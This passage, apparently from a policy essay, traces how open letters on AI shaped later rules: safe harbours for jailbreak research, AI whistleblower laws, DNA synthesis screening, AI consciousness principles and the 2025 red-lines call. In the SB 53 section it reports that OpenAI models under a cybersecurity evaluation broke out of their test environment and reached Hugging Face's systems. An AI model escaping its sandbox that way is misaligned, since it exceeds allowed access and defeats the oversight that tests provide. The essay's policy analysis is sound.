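The best alternative explanation is that OpenAI had already promised something similar. In July 2023, the White House obtained safety promises from AI companies, including one to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". That promise may explain why OpenAI was receptive, but not why it acted when it did or why other companies did not. Nearly a year after the companies made the promise, the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had kept it.

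OpenAI's change was mostly due to the researchers and not at all to the 350 signatures. The prospect of publication may have helped, because a company that reads a draft criticising its policies can still improve them before the draft is published. After publication, the other companies the letter addressed had no such deadline.

### The Copyright Office and later rules

Researchers also sought a legal exemption for their work. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201, and a petition asked it to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI systems, including biased or sexually explicit output. The transcript of the April 2024 hearing, *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024), lists Shayne Longpre, the paper's lead author, as a panellist.

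The government refused the proposed exemption for AI security research on 25 October 2024. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, found that researchers' difficulties arose from "third-party control of online platforms", not from section 1201. She added that legislators or another agency might be better placed to help. The Librarian of Congress accepted all her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official who said the refusal was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy".

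Perlmutter's reasoning is convincing for account bans, because a company closes an account under its contract with the customer, and a copyright exemption would not reopen it. It is less convincing for the lawsuits some researchers fear, since a company could still argue that a jailbreak bypassed a digital lock. Law360 notes that the federal telecommunications agency, which advises on these exemptions, made a different recommendation. The next regular round of exemptions is due in 2027.

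In 2025 Longpre and a larger group of researchers published a follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The paper repeated the call for legal safe harbours, which suggests that the first letter had not resolved the issue. It also proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover far more than security, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others.

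By then some developers were paying for a little of this research on terms they set. In August 2024 Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous topics. OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for one that defeated its biological safeguards, but accepted testers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google's AI bounty programme of October 2025 excluded jailbreaks. A bounty gives the company information on a topic it chooses, often from testers it chooses, whereas a safe harbour would let researchers decide who tests what and publish their findings.

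The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the closest match to the letter. In it, developers promise independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow listed rules of conduct. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The chapter covers only models with systemic risk, so it would not help someone studying plagiarism in an ordinary image generator. Developers still set the criteria for admitting evaluators.

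Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the safe harbour paper and helped draft the code, though he worked on its transparency chapter. Only an account from the drafters could show whether the promise came from the letter, from him or from existing practice in computer security.

### Thirteen employees and four principles

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 4 June 2024 with 13 signatures. Eleven signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Readers could not check those names, but the anonymity was some evidence for the complaint, since people who felt safe criticising their employer would have had less reason to hide their names. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the text.

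The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than anyone else about the risks of their systems and have only weak duties to tell governments, and none to tell the public. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much either, because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

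1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, or retaliate by interfering with benefits that an employee has already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let current and former employees raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
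4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The third and fourth principles differ in what an employee may reveal. William Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, defines a trade secret as information that could help another organisation replicate a system and take away the company's advantage. Confidential information is much broader and includes any non-public fact, such as an internal discussion or a description of a safety measure. An employee who tells a newspaper that she is worried about a model relies on the third principle, but she needs the fourth if she also hands over minutes of the meeting where managers dismissed her worry.

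The signatories limited the fourth principle by saying that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once their company has one, and should never release confidential information unnecessarily. This gives companies a reason to accept the second principle, because a good internal channel makes leaks less likely.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The first principle described something OpenAI had done. The company had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing vested equity (shares they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later signed the letter, refused. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity at stake at nearly $2 million. Quartz reported in June 2024 that he had lost it, but by then OpenAI had backed down.

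The letter could not have caused OpenAI's change of policy, because the change came first. Vox reported on the company's agreements in mid-May 2024. Sam Altman apologised within days, and OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the clauses. Computing's story about the letter, *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*, already mentioned the reversal. The letter's request closely matches OpenAI's new policy only because the signatories were asking every company to adopt what OpenAI had just conceded. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the reversal to media coverage, and that explanation is sufficient. Kokotajlo's private refusal to sign, and the reporting that followed, brought about the change sometimes credited to the letter.

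In October 2024 Anthropic wrote into its safety policy that it would not use non-disparagement clauses to discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns, which is close to the first half of the principle. OpenAI's embarrassment in May explains this better than the letter does, since any company with similar contracts could see that it might face the same embarrassment. Anthropic began removing such clauses from its standard agreements at the start of June, days before the letter, according to a July statement by one of its founders.

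Removing a clause from a contract doesn't stop every kind of retaliation. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and denied any connection with her objections. She denied the accusation. It is harder for outsiders to check why a company dismissed someone than whether a contract contains a clause. A law can at least give a court the power to investigate the reason for a dismissal.

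### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers at frontier developers since 1 January 2026. A developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent protected reports, or retaliate against an employee who makes one. Employees may make these reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with the power to act on them.

SB 53 meets about half of the second principle. Large developers must have an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it and report regularly to their directors. But the law does not require them to bring in an independent organisation or make the anonymity verifiable. An employee would have to trust that the company running the channel could not identify her, and the signatories did not want to have to rely on that trust.

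The law is much weaker on the third principle, for three reasons. First, it protects reports to officials and managers, not to the public. Second, it covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened other safeguards. Third, an employee who reports a danger, rather than a breach of SB 53 itself, must reasonably believe that the danger could be catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

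One of their examples shows how much this excludes. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, she might have struggled to argue that the break-in, though serious, would injure 50 people or cost a billion dollars. A software engineer on another team would have had no claim under SB 53 even if she had foreseen a catastrophe.

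There is only modest evidence that the letter influenced SB 53. The law came later and deals with the same problem, including contracts that silence staff. But its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, had been working on an earlier AI bill, SB 1047, since February 2024, before the letter appeared, and the final version of that bill also protected whistleblowers. The letter may still have strengthened his argument.

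### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It addresses the signatories' complaint about ordinary whistleblower laws more directly than SB 53 does. An employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in would have a much better case under the bill.

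Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, and anyone who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. The bill would prevent companies from using clauses signed in advance to force these disputes into private arbitration. It would not allow employees to give confidential documents to a newspaper, so passing it would not fulfil the fourth principle.

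The bill matches the letter well, but the match is not distinctive. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the federal law that has protected government employees for decades, so any experienced drafter could have extended it to AI companies. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by his office, Senator Chuck Grassley blames restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements for deterring reports to the government. Whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements in July 2024, and Grassley took up their complaint. The June letter was part of the same campaign, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the complaint or the May scandal.

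Advocates also wrote letters supporting the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes one that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, sent to Senator Bill Cassidy, who could move the bill forward because his committee has to consider it. As of June 2026, however, Legisletter listed no action beyond the bill's referral to that committee. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November.

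House members have also drafted whistleblower protections. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that a draft from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, combined them with a three-year block on state laws about model development. A lawmaker who wanted the protections might have had to accept the block. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was reworking a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws. Grassley's bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January unless lawmakers pass it or attach it to the defence bill first.

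### Why narrow requests are easier to grant

Companies could grant either letter's requests without agreeing on the probability of human extinction. For example, OpenAI could add "academic model safety research" to a policy, and readers could confirm the change the next day. Compliance with the 2023 pause letter would have been harder to check. Addressing a request to a named company also makes clear who is responsible for responding, while a request to "all AI labs" lets each lab wait for the others.

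A company could also grant either request on its own, whereas the 2026 letter from Google and OpenAI employees depended on companies acting together. A safe harbour at OpenAI would protect people who test OpenAI's models even if Midjourney kept banning people who test its own. OpenAI would lose little to competitors by acting first and might get useful reports of flaws.

Critics can object that narrow requests win only the concessions companies can make easily, and the concessions here largely support them. OpenAI promised not to sue academics, but such lawsuits would have embarrassed the company anyway. None of the seven companies fully provided the more demanding protection, a reliable way to keep researchers' accounts open, which requires staff and tolerance for some prompts that look like abuse. Employees got rid of clauses that had become a scandal, but none of the companies they addressed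 is known to have accepted the fourth principle, which would expose internal company discussions.

A concession that is minor for a company can still matter greatly to the person it protects. Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million at stake, a trivial sum for OpenAI but a very strong reason for most people to keep quiet. The exit clauses also had value to OpenAI, which gave up a threat that could have silenced every critic who had left. It dropped the clauses only when keeping them became more damaging than dropping them, and newspapers contributed more to that damage than the letter did.

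The objection applies less to legislation, because a government can impose requirements that a company would refuse to accept voluntarily, but less demanding proposals have tended to succeed so far. California narrowed its law to a few employees and very large dangers, while the broader federal bill remained in committee for more than a year.

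## Researchers' rules for their own work: protein design and machine consciousness

Signatories sometimes make rules for themselves instead of asking a company or government to act. DeepMind's founders did this in the 2018 weapons pledge, which nobody monitored. In March 2024, scientists who design proteins with AI made ten commitments about their own research. In February 2025, Conscium, a London company, published a letter supporting five principles for research that might produce conscious machines.

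### Ten commitments on protein design

AI models can now design proteins that don't exist in nature, which helps scientists develop vaccines and medicines but might also help someone make a toxin. In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on these risks. Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications, told GeekWire (2024) that the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA was the summit's "explicit model".

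The discussions led to *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), published on 8 March. According to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries signed it. They included the institute's director, David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize later that year, and an earlier laureate, Frances Arnold. A week after the launch, Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) reported 154 signatories, and the number reached 186 by April 2025.

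Only people who develop these tools could sign. Everyone else could join a separate list of supporters, so the main list says more about opinion inside the field than the pause letter's open list did. The signatories spoke for themselves, not their employers. This is what they promised:

| Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| 1. Do research that benefits society, and refrain from research likely to cause overall harm | Very little, since signatories judge the harm themselves |
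| 2. Support responses to disease outbreaks and other emergencies | Whether a signatory took part in one |
| 3. Buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that demonstrate industry-standard screening | Invoices, against a list of such suppliers |
| 4. Help to improve DNA screening | Published tools and tests |
| 5. Evaluate their own design software and reduce any meaningful risks | Whether they published an evaluation before the software |
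| 6. Help to improve methods of evaluation | Published research |
| 7. Review the field's capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings | Whether the meetings take place |
| 8. Report concerning research practices | Almost nothing, because such reports are usually private |
| 9. Communicate the benefits and risks of their research | Papers and software releases |
| 10. Revise the commitments as needed and share them with new members of the field | The published text |

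The third commitment comes closest to a standard. A protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until someone makes it. To do that, a laboratory normally orders DNA that encodes the protein, and the supplier can refuse. Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, explains the procedure in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it reviews the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

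This commitment also requires little of people who build AI models. Yann LeCun, who had opposed the pause letter, joined the list of supporters. DailyAI quotes his advice to regulate the synthesis machines, "not the AI research itself".

Checking compliance would require knowing where each laboratory buys its DNA and whether that supplier screens properly. The signatories suggested sharing a list of suppliers that do, and making screening a condition of publication. A journal could then ask for the supplier's name and proof of purchase with each paper. But these were suggestions, and signatories could carry out the commitments however they thought appropriate. The organisers told GeekWire that they did not intend to enforce anything.

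Even an honest buyer might choose a supplier that screens poorly or not at all. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* cites several tests showing that a determined person could get hazardous sequences from such suppliers.

The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, last updated in July 2025, provides a partial public record for the fifth commitment by cataloguing what the makers of biological AI tools have done about misuse. According to its entry for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs evaluated the risk of misuse, consulted experts and published a statement. No DeepMind researchers were among the first signatories in March 2024, when the company pointed to Google's own AI principles instead. Two signed later. Signing is therefore a poor guide to who takes precautions. An entry in the repository can also show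 that a developer ran an evaluation without showing that the evaluation was any good.

### American screening policy before the statement

The scientists promised to follow a practice that was already well established. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern about synthetic DNA to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups developed screening software a few years later. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) dates the industry consortium's first measures to 2009 and the US health department's first recommendations to 2010, both of which were voluntary.

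The first step towards a compulsory rule also came before the statement. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered synthetic DNA. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*, the order gave agencies that fund life-science research 180 days from the release of a forthcoming framework to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed it. The order therefore included the substance of the scientists' third commitment more than four months before they made it.

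Their summit came only days before the order, as UW Medicine's *AI safety summit on protein design* (2023) shows. The White House science office sent representatives, according to UW Medicine's *Institute for Protein Design holds AI safety summit*. Those officials are unlikely to have added a new DNA policy to an order covering the whole economy in the days that remained. The scientists may have learned from them what was coming. Arnold and another signatory, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, also sat on the president's council of science advisers, so the scientists and the government could have exchanged ideas long before anyone published a statement.

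### From the 2024 framework to the 2026 policy

The White House science office (OSTP) released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on 29 April 2024, seven weeks after the statement. The office said the executive order had called for the framework. The government had therefore decided to write it before the scientists spoke, so the timing is only weak evidence that their statement influenced it. The framework relied heavily on trust, because suppliers qualified by declaring that they complied.

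On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research. The order required agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to the health department's official notice, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The Trump administration kept the principle of using federal money to promote screening, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. But no replacement framework appeared in 2025.

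For more than a year it was hard to tell which rules applied. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the 2024 framework as already scrapped by the administration. Yet Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote on 2 October that a stricter screening standard would take effect on 13 October. Suppliers would have to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it.

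The replacement policy arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The same applies to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory.

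A supplier that wants certification must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check who its customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers and screening systems by simulating attacks. A new benchtop machine must not run a job unless a verified screening system has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use.

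A researcher who buys from an uncertified supplier could lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control what their laboratories order. By contrast, a scientist who breaks the 2024 promise risks only embarrassment if someone finds out.

The policy came after the third commitment and closely matches it, but the scientists can claim little credit for it. The 2023 order already contained the same rule, and the White House issued the new policy under Trump's order. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum to bipartisan concern about national security, support from industry and a series of biosecurity incidents. Showing that the protein designers also contributed would require an official's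 account.

The promise still matters for laboratories the policy doesn't cover, such as privately funded American ones and foreign ones without US grants. The signatories include scientists at Merck, Novo Nordisk and Peking University, some of whom may have no other obligation to avoid suppliers that don't screen orders. According to the *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* report, a follow-up workshop in January 2025 built on the commitments with recommendations for scientists and funders.

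Specialists who welcomed the new policy also found gaps in it, according to reactions collected by *Science* and relayed by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could evade the length threshold by buying short pieces from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, and many older machines are still in use. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would have enough money to do so much work so quickly.

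### A letter that asked for a law

Many people wanted Congress to pass a law covering every supplier, whoever the customer was. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to do this, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. That June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists, security experts and DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking for such a law. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, co-organised the letter, according to its *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

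This letter was easy for AI executives to sign because, as ChinaTalk notes, the cost of screening falls mainly on companies that make DNA and hardly at all on those that make AI models. The DNA manufacturers' signatures are more significant because these companies were asking for a duty on themselves, though they had a commercial reason to do so. Gammack writes that suppliers who skip screening may win orders that careful ones delay or refuse, and a law would remove that advantage.

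By November Congress had not passed the bill or a similar one in the House. The new policy came five months after the letter but left out the duty on all suppliers that the letter's signatories wanted. The policy also carried out an order from the previous year, so the letter at most sped it up.

### Five principles for research on conscious AI

The second group of researchers wanted to prevent the suffering of conscious machines, a harm that may never arise. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), Patrick Butlin, a philosopher at Oxford, and Theodoros Lappas, who teaches in Athens and works for Conscium, argue that people might soon build such machines and make them suffer, possibly in very large numbers because software is easy to copy.

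Butlin and Lappas do not claim that any existing system is conscious. They rely partly on a 2023 review that Butlin co-wrote, which used theories from neuroscience to list fourteen properties that would make consciousness more likely. No system had more than a few of these properties, but most of them, taken individually, seemed technically possible to build. The review assumed computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers estimated at least a 25% chance that successors to today's language models would be conscious within a decade, but warned against taking his exact numbers seriously. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that only living things can be conscious, which would rule out consciousness in ordinary computers.

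Given this disagreement, Butlin and Lappas propose that organisations publicly commit to principles like these:

1. Give priority to research on understanding and assessing AI consciousness, so as to prevent the mistreatment of conscious systems and learn what benefits and risks consciousness brings.
2. Develop conscious systems only if this contributes significantly to those aims, and use effective safeguards against the systems suffering or causing suffering.
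3. Move gradually towards systems that are more likely to be conscious or to have richer experiences, under strict and transparent safety protocols and with advice from outside experts.
4. Share knowledge with the public, researchers and authorities, but withhold what irresponsible people could use to build conscious systems and mistreat them or cause harm.
5. Avoid overconfident or misleading statements about understanding or creating conscious AI, and acknowledge the uncertainty.

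They intend these rules for any organisation doing advanced AI research, even one with no interest in consciousness, because the companies training the largest models are the most likely to create a conscious system by accident. They say an organisation that thinks it has created one should generally pause the work and not deploy the system.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had proposed a much stricter rule, a global moratorium on research into AI consciousness. Butlin and Lappas reply that a moratorium would not prevent accidents. The Perceiver's designers had already unintentionally given that AI architecture some elements of a global workspace, a mechanism that one leading theory links to consciousness. Without research, nobody would know how to recognise a conscious system or how to design a useful system that was not conscious.

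This is a good argument for developing tests, but a weaker one for deliberately building systems that might suffer. Butlin and Lappas accept some building because they expect real progress to require experiments. They compare the problem to animal research, where scientists should replace animals if they can, use fewer of them, and refine procedures to reduce harm. The comparison is useful but limited, because it is harder to tell whether an AI system is suffering than whether a mouse is in pain, which scientists can usually recognize.

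The fifth principle is also meant to address the risk that many people will come to believe a chatbot is conscious when it isn't. Butlin and Lappas worry that these people would then divert money and concern from humans to software. But they object to a company making its chatbot insist that it could not be conscious, since many experts think machine consciousness is possible.

### Signatories, critics and one adopter

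Conscium published its open letter in early February 2025, and Taipei Times (2025) reported more than 100 signatories. They included the computer scientist Anthony Finkelstein, other academics, people who work in AI, and the actor and writer Stephen Fry, who received much of the attention.

In *Suffering is Real. AI Consciousness is Not* (2025), the philosopher David McNeill and Emily Tucker, who directs a privacy centre at Georgetown Law, called the letter "essentially an advertisement". Conscium had funded the principles, its co-founder had helped to write them, and many signatories had direct ties to the company. A company that sells expertise in AI consciousness gains if people take the subject seriously. As with the 2023 copyright letter, this conflict of interest makes the signatures weaker evidence but does not weaken the letter's argument. The paper setting out the principles also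 went through an academic journal, which received it in September 2024, months before the publicity.

McNeill and Tucker also suspected that the letter was an attempt to pre-empt regulation, and compared it with the 2023 call for a pause. The comparison is poor because the pause letter's signatories wanted governments to regulate. Butlin and Lappas leave legal requirements aside and concentrate on rules that organisations adopt voluntarily or that funders impose, but they also want authorities to learn enough to write and enforce regulations. McNeill and Tucker are more convincing when they say that a voluntary promise from a technology company deserves little trust.

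McNeill and Tucker's deepest objection is that the danger is imaginary. They describe an algorithm as a tool that people use in thinking and can also follow mindlessly, so they argue that running the right algorithm would not produce a mind. They also reject putting a probability on machine consciousness, because they see no sound way to choose a starting figure and no data to correct it. Butlin and Lappas need only a realistic possibility, not a precise number, to justify precautions. But someone who accepts McNeill and Tucker's account of computation will reject even that possibility, and no experiment now available would settle the disagreement.

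By contrast, participants at a workshop described in PRISM's *Confronting a Future with Conscious Machines* broadly agreed with the principles, though one asked for more on accountability.

Only PRISM, the Partnership for Research into Sentient Machines, clearly claims to have adopted the principles, in its *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*. PRISM is hardly independent of Conscium. The page invites readers to sign Conscium's letter, and the two organisations led a workshop together in March 2025, according to PRISM's *AI UK 2025* (2025). PRISM also presents the principles as guidance for others, without explaining what it has changed in its own work. No frontier developer is known to have adopted them.

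### Who can enforce a promise

Protein designers depend on suppliers of synthetic DNA. A supplier that screens orders can stop a dangerous one even if the customer hasn't signed any commitment. Funders can require researchers to use such suppliers, just as NIH could withhold grants after the Berg letter.

Nobody has that kind of control over research that might create conscious machines. A company that rents out computing power can see how much a customer uses, but not whether the resulting model feels anything. Butlin and Lappas suggest that investors or other funders could require the principles, and a research foundation could easily make outside review a condition of its grants. But grant conditions would not reach the companies that most worry Butlin and Lappas, which train the largest models with commercial money. Those companies' investors have little reason to insist on a rule that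 might delay a product.

It also helps that almost everyone, whatever their politics, agrees that synthetic DNA can do harm and that a stranger should not be able to order the genes of a deadly virus. An official list can name many of the dangerous sequences, though AI can make new ones that the list would miss. People disagree about whether machine consciousness involves any harm to prevent. A developer that believes software can't be conscious could adopt the second and third principles and change nothing, because it wouldn't consider any of its systems conscious.

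A developer could avoid this problem with a narrower promise to assess each new model against the fourteen properties and publish the result before release. Outsiders could then check whether it had kept the promise without first agreeing on what consciousness is. They can already partly check compliance with the fifth principle this way, because anyone can read a company's announcements or ask its chatbot whether it is conscious.

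Neither list of signatories shows who has complied. For DNA the evidence at least exists, in invoices and in the records that certified suppliers must now keep, but publishing it is risky. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, but they also want enough uncertainty that a criminal can't easily work out which of the others would fill a dangerous order. A public list of careful suppliers, which the protein designers suggested, would help that criminal narrow the search. A journal could instead check invoices in confidence and publish only the names of laboratories that had complied. The American government can keep less secret, since researchers need to know which suppliers it has certified. But some suppliers will screen without seeking a certificate, so a criminal could not safely assume that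 an uncertified one would fill the order.

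## The 2025 calls for red lines and a ban on superintelligence

In autumn 2025 two campaigns asked for prohibitions that only governments could impose, unlike the rules scientists can adopt for their own laboratories. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked for an international agreement on what nobody may do with AI or allow AI to do. A month later the Future of Life Institute asked for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task.

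### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the call for red lines on 22 September 2025 at a UN meeting for the organisation's 80th anniversary. The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded. According to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. Those totals have since grown to more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

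The organisers accept only people and organisations of some standing and review each submission before publishing it, as a precaution against false signatures like those that embarrassed the organisers of the pause letter. Several signatories work for developers, among them Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company. Jackson (2025) pointed out in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not sign. She thought the demand for binding rules set the call apart from the texts they had signed in 2023. That is true of the extinction statement, but the pause letter, which Musk signed, had also asked governments to step in.

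The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". This request is much easier to judge than the one about extinction because anyone can check in January 2027 whether an agreement exists.

The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, gives examples of both uses and behaviours that governments could prohibit. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains the difference. A ban on a use restricts the people who deploy a system, so nobody could use AI for mass surveillance even if the system were capable of it. A ban on a behaviour restricts the system's design. For example, a system would have to refuse to help make a biological weapon, however cleverly a user phrased the request.

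The request does not include any of these examples. The organisers write that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. A former president, a chemist and an OpenAI employee could therefore all sign with different red lines in mind.

Most of the examples also had some precedent before the call:

| Example of a red line | Nearest rule or agreement | Date |
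|---|---|---|
| AI must not decide to launch nuclear weapons | The US and Chinese leaders agreed that people should keep control | 2024 |
| No weapons that kill without meaningful human control | None; governments will continue their talks until 2028 | – |
| No social scoring or mass surveillance | UNESCO recommendation against both; EU ban on public social scoring | 2021 and 2024 |
| AI must not pass itself off as a person | Chatbot disclosure rules in California and the EU | 2019 and 2024 |
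| No sexual abuse material or hidden manipulation of children | G7 commitments on child safety | 2026 |
| No self-replication without human authorisation | Statement by Chinese and Western scientists, which binds nobody | 2024 |
| No systems that people cannot shut down | Universal Guidelines for AI, which are voluntary | 2018 |

The organisers reasonably cite precedents like these to show that agreement is possible. But the same precedents would also make it hard to credit the call if a government now adopted one of these lines. The general idea of red lines also predates the call. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes a March 2024 meeting in Beijing where Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, among others, called for them.

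### The route to a treaty

The organisers suggested how governments might reach an agreement. A "coalition of the willing" would promote red lines in the G7, the G20 and the BRICS group. The UN's new scientific panel on AI would publish a brief on clear, verifiable red lines, and governments would endorse a first set at a summit in India in February 2026. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meeting in Geneva that July, would include a list of red lines in its outcome document. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of ministers would launch them.

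Even if all of this had worked, treaty talks would only have been starting at the end of 2026, the date by which the signatories had requested an enforceable agreement. The timetable makes sense only if the agreement due that year was a political declaration, with enforcement to follow.

No coalition of states is known to have published a draft list. France, which chairs the G7 in 2026, named AI safety as a priority. But according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the G7's commitments mostly concerned children, and its other AI discussions centred on supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure. The organisers of the call held six workshops in five countries and dealt with diplomats from over twenty. They report that the same six areas of risk came up every time, from help with weapons of mass destruction to mass manipulation. This is weak evidence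 of what governments would sign, because the organisers convened the workshops themselves. Their account of political support also needs some care, because in describing events since the launch they name Pope Francis, who had died five months before it, and US Vice-President JD Vance, whose government opposes global governance of AI.

The scientific panel came closer to fulfilling its role. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, before the call, and two of the call's signatories, Bengio and Ressa, became its co-chairs. Its preliminary report in July 2026 covered seven areas, from AI science to human rights. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that it may be too late to act on a risk by the time the evidence for it is clear.

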